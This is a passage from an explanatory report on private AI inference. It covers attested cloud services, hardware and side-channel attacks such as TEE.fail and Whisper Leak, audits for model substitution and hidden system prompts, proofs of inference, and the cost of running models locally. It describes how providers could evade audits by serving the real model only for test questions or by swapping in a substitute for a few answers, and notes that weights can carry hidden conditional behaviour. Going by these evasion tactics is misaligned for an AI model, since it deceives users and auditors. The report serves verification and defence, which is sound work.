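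The log would make a secret government order harder to carry out. If officials made Apple ship a version that copied questions, no device would use it until its fingerprint appeared in the log. But Apple could run that version for up to 90 days before it had to publish the software, and until then the fingerprint would look no different from that of a routine bug fix.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that, for components that could leak user data, attestation now relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so one company's stolen key should not be enough to forge it. Apple still approves all the software. The company said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

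These data centres run AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the most capable server model in a family that Apple built with Google. Apple reports that its graders were about 10 percent more satisfied with the Pro model's text answers than with those of its standard server model, AFM 3 Cloud. The graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to the previous year's model on 64.7 percent of prompts and preferred the older model on 8.7 percent. These comparisons are all between Apple's own models, so they don't show how much capability a user gives up by choosing Apple's private service over ChatGPT or Claude.

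### Google, Meta and the independents

Google makes the strongest claim about capability. Its *Private AI Compute* says the design lets features use the company's most capable Gemini models in the cloud. According to a Google technical brief, the protected machines use Google's own AI chips and run only attested software, and administrators cannot access them.

The main outside evidence is a review by NCC Group, a security firm that Google hired. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a study of the architecture and then a closer review of selected components. In the full report, NCC Group (2025) said it had not covered some of these components thoroughly, including the relay that hides users' addresses. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the firm found a timing flaw in that relay that could unmask users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low, arguing that traffic from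 many users at once makes it hard to match a question to a person.

Meta lets eligible researchers inspect the software but not the model or the system prompts. A WhatsApp user can turn on a report of what her phone sent and which attestations it received. Meta's first private features, such as message summaries, ran on small models. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to Meta AI, uses the Spark model that Meta had released the month before. Incognito Chat handled only text at launch, and Meta set it to decline or redirect some questions.

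Confer is an independent assistant from Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal. Freedom of the Press Foundation explains that the user's device creates and stores the encryption key, and that people with the skills can check the code on the server. In *Confer*, heise online could not establish which model the assistant used but presumed it was open-weight. In March 2026, Confer became a supplier to Meta. Muffett, in *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*, quotes Marlinspike's plan to build Confer's privacy technology into Meta AI while Confer stays independent.

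| Service | What outsiders can inspect | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Every production release as a compiled program, and some source code | Apple's own, up to AFM 3 Cloud Pro |
| Google Private AI Compute | Mainly a commissioned review of selected parts | Gemini, including the most capable versions, according to Google |
| Meta Private Processing | Software, for eligible researchers, but not the model or prompts | Spark for Incognito Chat |
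| Confer | Server code | Not disclosed at launch, probably open-weight |
| Tinfoil | Fingerprints of the system software and the weights | Open-weight models |

Tinfoil, a smaller company, has the protected software reject any weights that don't match a published fingerprint, according to its own documentation. Attestation for other services covers less. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar examined a private route offered by the AI service Venice and found that its gateway assembled its code at startup, so the attestation did not establish exactly what code ran. Someone could also have added a remote-login key without the attestation showing it. Bednar still thought the attestation was much better than an unsupported promise, but "private inference" clearly covers systems that offer proof of very different things.

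### What the privacy costs

Trusted hardware slows a model down only slightly, because the model still computes on unencrypted numbers. Most of the extra work is encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the GPU. A 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chip measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for most typical queries, and almost none for large models and long texts. Nvidia has since released newer chips, but nothing about the method suggests that the slowdown will grow.

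The alternatives keep the plain text off every server, so users don't have to trust the hardware. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025), which presents a private chat system designed around the H100, describes existing privacy techniques as either lowering answer quality or running several orders of magnitude slower.

One such technique is multi-party computation, which splits the question between companies. If the tenant's message contains the number 7 and the model has to multiply it by a weight of 3, her phone can split 7 into 52 and −45 and send one part to each of two companies. Each multiplies its part by 3, giving 156 and −135. Neither number reveals the 7, but together they add up to 21, the right answer. Real systems choose the parts at random from an enormous range. Some of the model's other operations can't be done on each part separately, and for these the two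 companies must keep exchanging messages.

SIGMA, a two-server system published in 2024, took around 40 seconds to produce one token (a word or piece of a word) with a 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take more than three hours, while an ordinary server producing 50 tokens a second would finish in six seconds. The questions also stop being private if the companies running the two servers combine their data.

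Homomorphic encryption needs only one company. The server adds and multiplies encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the phone decrypts the result. Researchers have run models with seven or eight billion weights this way and report roughly half a minute to two minutes per token on GPUs. The strongest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Encrypted computation may become useful for short, sensitive tasks on small models, but for now a capable private advisor has to rely on trusted hardware.

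### How the hardware fails

Mistakes in the surrounding software can undo the protection while every attestation still looks valid. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of the system before Meta launched it. The audit found 28 problems, eight of them severe. The server loaded some settings after the processor had taken its fingerprint, so a malicious insider could have used them to add code that copied every message. The attestation also lacked the fresh random number, so someone who broke into one server once could have reused its attestation indefinitely to run a fake server anywhere that phones would have trusted.

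Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and published its reasons. Trail of Bits concluded that the approach can work but that other companies are likely to repeat these mistakes, so a service that nobody has audited deserves less trust than Meta's does now.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. In late 2025 several research teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection with cheap equipment. The processors encrypt what they write to memory, but to save time many encrypt the same data at the same address identically every time. An attacker who puts a small circuit board between the processor and its memory can record the encrypted data and learn from the repetitions, or feed old contents back to the processor.

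Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and their colleagues, used a board costing about $50 against Intel and AMD processors with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, worked on newer memory with less than $1,000 of equipment. The Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers extracted keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations, which let them pass off an unprotected computer as a protected one, and they extended the attack to Nvidia's GPU protections. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what these products promise to stop.

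Attacks that require physical access to the machine are of little use to remote hackers, but the provider has that access, and the hardware is supposed to keep the provider out. Meta has reduced this risk by restricting which processors its system trusts and listing them in an outside log, so a key stolen from a chip elsewhere should not work. Apple relies on sealed servers and checks of its supply chain. These measures should stop a dishonest technician, but they are weaker protection against a company that decides as a whole to read the questions.

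The user also has to trust the chip maker. Meta excludes collusion with its hardware suppliers from the threats it defends against. InfoQ (2025) quotes an anonymous forum commenter's point that a manufacturer holding the keys could share access willingly or under compulsion. The comment is thin evidence, but the reasoning is sound. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American companies, so a government with authority over them could use them to compromise many competing private advisors. In Apple's original design and Google's own-chip design, the provider and the chip maker are the same company, which removes an independent check.

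### What leaks around the encryption

Advisors usually send an answer a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece. An internet provider or government that watches the connection can therefore guess at the subject. In a 2025 test of this attack, which they called Whisper Leak, Microsoft researchers trained software to pick out conversations about the legality of money laundering from the encrypted traffic of 28 models. In a simulation with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every targeted one, the software flagged no ordinary conversations for many of the models, but it caught only about 5 to 20 percent of the targeted ones.

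A government looking for people to investigate may accept missing most of its targets if the attack raises few false alarms. Trusted hardware doesn't prevent the leak, which occurs on the network outside it. OpenAI, Microsoft and some other providers responded by adding random text to their replies, which makes the attack less effective but still possible. Meta also had to hide the amount of traffic between its protected software and the models that classify requests, because its own staff might have used it to work out how a request was classified.

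Web search is a more ordinary source of leaks. When the model needs current information, Meta's system sends a search phrase in plain text to Meta's servers and then to a search engine. The system doesn't attach the user's identity, limits each phrase to 100 characters, and sends at most five per question. Users can turn search off. When it is on, Meta can still learn what somebody is worried about from a phrase such as "tenant deposit withheld broken boiler Leeds".

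### Nobody to notice a threat

eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinize an AI system when even its provider cannot see the questions. A provider can still run a safety classifier inside the protected area and refuse dangerous requests, as Meta does. But nobody can review a worrying conversation or compare it with earlier ones. On such a service, OpenAI would have missed both the Tumbler Ridge account and the Chinese police operation.

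A provider could write an exception into the protected software that sends credible threats of violence to a reviewer. With attestation, researchers could read the exception in the published program and check that it went no further, which they could not do with an ordinary privacy policy. But attackers could read it too, and once the mechanism existed, a government could demand that the provider widen it. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* notes that no court has yet tested how the design stands up to a subpoena.

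The conflict between privacy and monitoring is sharpest for the most capable models, which providers most want to monitor, as Anthropic's storage rule for Fable 5 showed. If superhuman advice were dangerous in the wrong hands, its provider might well keep the best model on a monitored service and offer a weaker one on a private service.

### The powers that remain

A provider that cannot read the tenant's question can still decide how the model answers it. Meta records fingerprints of its models and system prompts in the public log but keeps the contents private. An outsider can see that the prompt changed on a given day, but not whether Meta fixed a typo or told the model to favour a product. Checking what a provider serves requires additional methods.

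Anonymity limits whom a provider can single out. The gateway cannot identify who sent a request, so the provider cannot easily give the tenant one model and her landlord another. The provider also has no readable history for estimating which users are least likely to leave. But the phone sends the earlier conversation with each new question, so the provider could still write a prompt instructing the model to treat people differently according to what they have written.

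A slant that affects everyone may be harder to catch on a private service. An ordinary provider can search its query logs for one, but on a private service nobody has the full set of answers. Researchers can still send the service test questions, and users can share replies, but the chance of detection, p, probably falls in the toy model.

The provider can also still end access. It knows which account is requesting an anonymous credential when it issues one, so it could refuse to serve a banned user or a whole country. Meta says it would consider disabling Private Processing if a flaw weakened its guarantees and no fix was in sight. An export order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 would work just as well against a private service, because the provider could comply by turning off its servers.

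## Checking which model and instructions are being served

A private service can hide the tenant's question from its provider's staff and still answer it with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Model substitution means serving a different or altered model under the name of the advertised one. Some of it is fraud, and some happens because the advertised model is busy and software sends part of the traffic elsewhere. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how the problem looks from outside. An auditor sends prompts x to the service, receives answers y, and must decide whether

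P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x)

where P_spec is the probability that the advertised model would give that answer and P_actual is the probability that the service gives it. One answer settles nothing, because models choose their words partly at random, so the auditor has to compare many. A test can go wrong in two ways. Its false-alarm rate is how often it accuses an honest provider, and its power is how often it catches a dishonest one.

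The provider can make the auditor's job harder by swapping in a quantized copy of the model, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and can lose some quality. It can also send only some requests to the cheaper model, or recognize well-known test questions and use the real model only for those.

The equation is also too strict, because honest providers run the same model in different ways. They vary the randomness of the wording, discourage repetition to different degrees and add default system prompts, usually without documenting any of it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a provider as honest if any configuration on a list of legitimate ones could explain its answers. A longer list reduces false accusations but makes cheating harder to detect.

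### Comparing many answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared a service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. They scored each pair of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both had the same token, and then calculated

distance = W₁ + W₂ − 2B

The distance is W₁ + W₂ − 2B, where W₁ is the average score for pairs of the service's answers, W₂ is the average for pairs of trusted answers, and B is the average for pairs with one of each. If W₁ and W₂ are both 12 and B is 9, the distance is 6. If the same model wrote all the answers, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To test whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the distance is at least that large.

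Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantized and watermarked copies, with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. In summer 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses where customers' software sends requests) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Some endpoints' answers differed more than a different model's would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

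Honest differences in settings or software can also set off the test, so the eleven cases may not all be fraud. Cai and colleagues found large distances between copies of the same model even at a reputable provider, and the test did no better than chance when a provider substituted only a fifth of the answers. Other checks that rely on the text alone did badly against quantized copies. Classifiers trained to tell these copies from the originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing. On MMLU, a standard knowledge test, the original Llama-3 70B scored 78.17 percent and a quantized copy scored 77.84.

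API-TAIL, the method that Mei and colleagues published in October 2026, is designed for a provider that substitutes only some answers. Honest settings shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute leaves a few odd ones. The auditor runs the advertised model over each answer and measures how surprising the text is to that model:

z = (observed surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

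The auditor then finds the randomness setting that brings the scores closest to balancing around zero, which removes most of the shared shift, and counts the answers that still score above 3. In one setup, more than 7 such answers out of 200 were enough to accuse the provider.

Mei and colleagues tested this audit on 26 honest endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 percent. When they mixed a substitute's answers into 10 percent of 200 requests, the median detection rate across 16 combinations of model, answer length and substitute was 99 percent. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics chip.

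API-TAIL was worst at detecting the previous Qwen release of the same size, which is the substitute a provider is most likely to have available. With short answers, it detected that model in 33 or 42 percent of audits, depending on who served it. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the rate never rose above 7 percent, even when a quarter of the answers were substitutes. API-TAIL also flagged one endpoint in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones because the provider adds its own system prompt, a practice it documents. A flag is therefore a reason to ask the provider questions, and some providers will have a good explanation.

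API-TAIL requires the model's weights, so nobody outside the provider can use it on a closed model. Log probabilities show how likely each token was under the model. Cai and colleagues consider comparing them the strongest software check, but outsiders can do this only if the provider shares them. In March 2025, Anthropic's API returned none, and OpenAI's returned them for the top 20 candidates at each position.

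An auditor without access to a closed model's weights can still use Gao's test to compare answers saved from the service today with its answers next month. In the 2024 experiments, the test detected further training of a small Llama model more than half the time, even after a single short round. It can reveal an unannounced change to an advisor, but not what changed or why.

### Marking the reasoning summary

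A second October 2026 method is aimed at closed models, and it needs the provider's help. Many services show a short summary of the model's reasoning next to the answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, put a hidden statistical mark in that summary. Before launch, a trusted auditor uses a secret key to pick about 30 percent of the vocabulary for each model. The auditor then trains an adapter, the same kind of small add-on that a provider could use to slant answers, to make the model favour those tokens in its summaries. Later the auditor needs only the summary and the key:

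Z = (C − μ) ÷ σ

A summary's score is (C − μ)/σ, where C is the number of favoured tokens in the summary, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that number for genuine summaries of the same length. If genuine summaries of 100 tokens contain 50 favoured ones on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a summary with 32 scores −3.6 and looks like it came from a substitute model.

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the method caught an average of 99.9 percent of substitutions on mathematics questions, 97.5 percent on general questions and all of them on programming questions. The main tests used four open models with at most seven billion weights each, far smaller than a commercial advisor. Rewriting the summaries lowered the detection rate on mathematics to 79 percent. A forger who trained a substitute on marked summaries fooled the auditor up to 63 percent of the time.

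The mark certifies only the summary, so a provider could answer the tenant with a cheap model and use the advertised one to write the summary. Zhang and colleagues also define a model's identity as its family and size, so a version the provider had retrained to favour landlords would still count as the same model.

### Proving the computation

Cryptographic proofs let users check which model produced each answer. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short code that matches only those weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produce exactly that text from the given prompt and random seed. The user's computer can check the proof without having the weights or rerunning the model.

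*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that, for an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, generating a proof for a request of 4,096 tokens (prompt and answer combined) took 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, about 50 times as long as running the model. This costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on one processor core. Older systems were much slower. *DiFR* (2025) cites one that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion weights.

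Proving answers is still expensive for a mass service. Even if ChatGPT's model were this small, proving one answer a week for each of its 1.2 billion users would cost about $77 million a week, four times what OpenAI's ads earn.

The provider also has to serve a version of the model whose computations it can prove. Ordinary inference rounds numbers differently on different machines, so Solberg uses exact whole-number arithmetic instead. For the 32-billion-weight model, the whole-number version's first choice of token matched the original's at 86.3 percent of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer models had test scores within 1.7 points of the originals. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights completely.

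FlashProve, Anthropic's proof system, hides the weights. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) report in *Maverick* that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on one chip to prove a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt to a 400-billion-weight model, and that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. Solberg notes that proving requests in batches is much faster, but that FlashProve does not check the random choice of words and that an answer the provider cut short would pass as complete.

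Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes proofs for closed models that also commit the provider to its hidden system prompts. Each proof covers only randomly chosen parts of the computation and the answer, to save work. Under the default settings, a provider could substitute just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song acknowledges this and calculates that lowering this limit from 50 percent to 10 percent would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as much work. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of chip time.

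Faster proofs are possible if users accept a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the model's internal values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along one path through the network. An earlier full proof system took 388 seconds on the same seven-billion-weight model. The method assumes that models can be told apart by their internal values, and the proof must include some of the weights, which a closed provider would dislike.

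For open-weight models, the user's device can check the server's work. Most of that work is multiplying tables of weights by lists of numbers, and the device can test a result using a random combination of the table's rows. Suppose the server multiplies a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the list (5, 6) and returns (17, 39). The device picks two random numbers, say 2 and 7, and uses them to combine the rows into (23, 32). Multiplying that by (5, 6) gives 307, and so does 2 × 17 + 7 × 39. If the server had returned 38 instead of 39, the second sum would be 300 and the device would reject the answer.

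Combining all the rows would take as long as the original multiplication, so Merbaum and colleagues encode the public weights in advance, and the device then needs only a few rows of the encoded copy. The server does almost no extra work. On a fast connection, an ordinary laptop received 7 to 15 checked tokens a second from a 400-billion-weight model that it could not have run by itself.

### Attested software and published prompts

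Remote attestation can cover the weights as well as the software. Cai and colleagues consider it the strongest defence against substitution, but the provider has to adopt it, and someone has to confirm that the weights' fingerprint belongs to the advertised model. Anyone can calculate the fingerprint if the weights are open, but an outside auditor would have to inspect closed weights and vouch for the match. Without that confirmation, the fingerprint shows only that the model has not changed since the last check.

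None of this shows the tenant what instructions the model received. A provider can publish its system prompt, as xAI promised to do after Grok's unsolicited comments about South Africa, but the tenant has only the provider's word that the published text is the one in use. Asking the model to repeat its instructions provides weak confirmation, because a hidden line could instruct it to repeat something else. Cai and colleagues gave models from three other developers a one-line prompt stating that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models identified themselves as LLaMA most of the time.

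Two better checks are possible. With open weights, an auditor can run the model with the published prompt and compare its answers with the service's. API-TAIL flagged the endpoint that had its own prompt, which suggests that differences in prompts can show up in the text. On an attested service, anyone could calculate the published prompt's fingerprint and look for it in the public log. WhatsApp's log already holds prompt fingerprints, so Meta would only need to publish the prompts.

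Publishing the prompt has some value even when nobody can check it. In the toy model of slant, publishing a false prompt raises L, the provider's loss if somebody finds out, because the provider would have lied in writing. But a published prompt usually leaves out what the provider's software adds to a particular request, such as notes from the tenant's earlier chats.

| Method | Does the auditor need the weights? | Can it check a closed model? |
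|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers with a trusted copy | Yes, or a trusted service that has them | No |
| Comparing answers with the same service's older ones | No | Yes, but only for changes |
| Counting odd answers (API-TAIL) | Yes | No |
| Comparing log probabilities | Yes | No |
| Marked reasoning summaries | No, after the setup | Yes, with the provider's help |
| Checking on the user's device | Yes | No |
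| Proofs that leak the weights (Sable) | No | Not safely |
| Proofs that hide the weights (FlashProve) | No | Yes, at a high cost |
| Remote attestation | Only to identify the fingerprint | Yes, if somebody vouches for the fingerprint |
| Published system prompt | Yes, to test it by comparing answers | Only through attestation or a proof |

### Changes too rare to find

Methods that test a sample of answers can miss a change that affects very few of them. If the provider alters a fraction ρ of all answers, the chance that n random probes meet at least one is

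1 − (1 − ρ)^n

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 affected 0.03 percent of traffic, so ρ is 0.0003. A researcher who sent 1,000 random questions would have had a 26 percent chance of getting at least one altered answer. With 10,000 questions, the chance would have been 95 percent. In general, a 95 percent chance takes about 3 ÷ ρ questions.

Recognizing an altered answer is harder than receiving one. If the researcher spots only one altered answer in ten, the effective ρ falls to 0.00003, and the chance of detecting one with 10,000 probes falls back to 26 percent. False alarms make detection harder still. A check that wrongly suspects 1 percent of normal answers would flag about 100 of them in 10,000 probes, while only about three of the answers would be altered. The lowest substitution rate at which Mei and colleagues tested API-TAIL was 5 percent, more than 160 times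 Anthropic's figure.

The formula also assumes that every probe is equally likely to detect the change. The Fable 5 safeguard applied to requests about building frontier models, so questions about rental deposits would not have detected it, however many were asked. A provider could also alter answers only for certain accounts, and a researcher's new account would then never receive them. Auditors need far fewer questions if they know which subject to test. If a provider altered 30 percent of answers on one subject, ten questions on that subject would have a 97 percent chance of turning up at least one altered answer. Auditors should therefore spend much of their effort on subjects where the provider has a motive to alter answers, and collect answers from volunteers with ordinary accounts.

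Proofs could avoid both problems. Users' apps could pick 10,000 real answers at random, after the provider had sent them, and demand a proof of each. The chance of including an altered answer would still be 95 percent at ρ = 0.0003, but the sample would come from real users and subjects, including any that the provider had targeted. An altered answer would have no valid proof, so nobody would have to judge its wording. At Solberg's price, the 10,000 proofs would cost about $640. For now, this would work only with open-weight models of moderate size whose provider serves the exact version. The provider would also have to disclose its system prompt or commit to it, since otherwise it could alter answers by changing the prompt.

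### Identity and impartiality

Even if every check succeeds, and the tenant knows that the advertised model wrote her answer under the published instructions, the advice could still be slanted. The slants that Betley and colleagues measured, and GPT-4o's flattery, came from the advertised models themselves. If a provider trains a slant into its model before committing to the weights, each proof confirms that the slanted model answered. Weights can also contain hidden behaviour that appears only under particular conditions.

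A proof also gives little assurance about the material the model was given. Song says his proofs do not cover whether outside tools return true results, so a provider could still slant a proven answer through its choice of search sources.

Verifying the model's identity makes tests for bias more useful, because a provider could otherwise give researchers a fair model and the tenant a slanted one. With verification, she would know that the researchers' results applied to the model that answered her, although they might never have tested it on disputes over deposits.

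## The capability lag and hardware cost of local advisors

If the tenant doesn't want to rely on a provider's model, she can download an open-weight one and run it on her own computer, but it will usually give her worse advice. The best models are closed, and even the strongest open-weight model is some months behind them. That model also needs a server, so one that fits on her home computer will be further behind.

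### From the best closed model to the best open one

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch scores models on an index that combines many benchmark tests. To measure the lag on a given day, it found the last date when the best open-weight model available that day would have matched the leading model. It counted the two as matched if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of random resamplings of the test results. This rule favours the open models, and the lag grows to six months if they must have the higher score outright.

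The gap averaged 8 index points, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so "four months" understates the gap. Epoch adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and that companies with closed models do not always release their best ones.

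Evidence for the first point came in October, when the model-testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that tests with private questions or answers make up 60 percent of it. The gap between the best closed and best open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12, though tuning may not explain the whole change, because the new index also has different tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights, and the best model that people could download scored 32. Moonshot has since released Kimi's weights, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. The closed model Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 65, which is 19 points above Kimi, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

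The same gap looks modest when measured in time. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes an analysis by research engineer Sebastian Raschka, who compares the release date of each open-weight model with the date a closed model first scored as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was 64 days old, and most other open models were two to six months behind. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, so Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days. Lags measured on release day are therefore minimums, since they grow daily until a better open model is released.

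Other tests give longer lags. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers hacking skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results on hacking and on reading photos of half-built furniture.

| What the test measured | Best open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, January–May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Several | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
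| General capability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| A simulated 32-step attack on a company network (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking index, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | Not named | About 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking ability through most of 2025, so its figures suggest that the gap is closing. But AISI warns that GLM-5.2's results do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more positive about open models in *Are Open Models Catching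 Up?*, arguing that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success.

The tenant's questions are easier than any of these tests. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the top model in the last week of November was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,527 points. The open-weight Kimi K3 had 1,488, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese technology news site. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the leader's expected share of votes is

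1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

People would therefore prefer Gemini's answer only about 56 percent of the time. But they vote for the answer they like, which may not be the more accurate one, as GPT-4o's flattery showed.

### From the best open model to one that fits at home

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming graphics card, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. According to Longterm Wiki, which summarizes such research, the lag was six or seven months on three of Epoch's four measures and 12 months on the fourth, votes on Arena. Epoch cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. Epoch's list of work on open models, which runs to the end of October 2026, includes no newer estimate for home hardware.

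Epoch's May table allows a rough update. It scores Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of an Alibaba model with 35 billion weights that would fit on such a card. At the end of February 2026, the scores were:

- 156.6 for the best closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro
- 148.2 for the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.5
- 144.9 for Qwen 3.5 Flash

OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the home-sized model was at least ten months behind. Most of its 11.8-point deficit came from the gap between closed and open models. The other 3.3 points, lost by using a model small enough to run at home, are within the uncertainty of the scores. However, Alibaba's hosted version may run at higher precision than a home computer could manage.

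People who run these models at home give longer estimates of the lag. At a 2026 conference, Ahmad Osman predicted that one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and he called this conservative (AI Engineer, 2026). GLM-5.2 roughly equalled the best closed models of February 2026 on AISI's short tasks, so his prediction implies a lag of nearly two years. According to the transcript, he also said that a 27-billion-weight Qwen model on an older card beats Meta's Llama 3 405B, which came out a year and a half earlier. The small model may have caught up well before he made the comparison. The estimates also depend on the kind of work tested. He judges models by long coding jobs, while Epoch's 2025 estimate relied mostly on exam-style questions.

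### How much memory a model needs

A computer can run a model at a reasonable speed only if the weights fit in fast memory. The space they take is

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

because a byte is eight bits. (Parameters are the weights, counted individually.) A 27-billion-parameter model stored with 4 bits per weight needs 13.5 GB, which fits on a good graphics card. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters needs 525 GB, slightly too much even for a desktop computer with 512 GB.

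Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts because developers usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, in 4-bit form. The formula gives 500 GB, but Artificial Analysis (2026) puts the actual size at about 595 GB.

Context takes up memory as well. As a conversation goes on, the model stores a set of numbers for each token so that it does not have to reread everything before writing the next word. In a typical design with 48 layers, each storing 2,048 numbers of two bytes per token, that comes to

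48 × 2,048 × 2 ≈ 197,000 bytes per token

A conversation of 32,000 tokens, roughly a long lease and a few pages of discussion, therefore needs another 6.3 GB of memory, which brings the total for the 27-billion-parameter model to about 20 GB. At 128,000 tokens the context alone takes 25 GB, and the total no longer fits on a 32 GB card. Some newer models use less memory for context. Hosted services offer contexts of up to a million tokens.

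Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a limited set of values, 16 at four bits and 256 at eight. The software reduces the rounding error by choosing a separate scale for each small group of weights. The loss in quality can be slight, as it was for the quantized Llama model that Cai and colleagues tested on general knowledge. Below four bits the errors usually grow quickly, and small models have less spare capacity to absorb them. A test of general knowledge may also miss damage to long chains of reasoning, where one mistake spoils the rest.

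### How fast it can answer

To write one token, the processor has to read every weight it uses from memory. This sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. A desktop card with 1,800 GB/s of bandwidth could generate at most 133 tokens a second with the 13.5 GB model. A laptop with 120 GB/s would generate fewer than nine, which is still faster than most people read.

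Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, in which the weights are divided into many groups and the model reads only a few groups for each token. If a trillion-parameter model uses 49 billion parameters at a time, it reads 24.5 GB per token at 4 bits, and memory with 800 GB/s allows about 33 tokens a second. The other weights still have to be in memory, because the next token may use them. Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter model uses only 3 billion per token, or 1.5 GB, so its ceiling on the same laptop is 80 tokens a second.

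Actual speeds are lower than these ceilings. Reasoning models also write a lot of text before they answer. At 33 tokens a second, the tenant would wait a minute and a half for 3,000 tokens of reasoning before seeing the first word of advice.

### What three set-ups cost

A shortage of memory chips that began in late 2025 raised the price of computers and graphics cards, and prices have been unstable since. The prices and working speeds below are therefore round assumptions, including $6,000 for a workstation built around the kind of card that Epoch priced at under $2,500 in August 2025.

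Suppose each user asks 20 questions a day and the model writes 1,000 tokens for each, including its reasoning. That is 7.3 million tokens a year, or about 29 million over a machine's four-year life. A thousand people use the shared server, which can write 1,000 tokens a second in total. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds less than a dollar per million tokens in each case.

| Set-up | Assumed price | Model at 4 bits | Ceiling for one user | Cost per million tokens |
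|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with 32 GB at 120 GB/s | $2,000 | 35 billion parameters, 3 billion active | 80 tokens a second | $69 |
| Workstation with a 32 GB card at 1,800 GB/s | $6,000 | 27 billion parameters, all active | 133 tokens a second | $206 |
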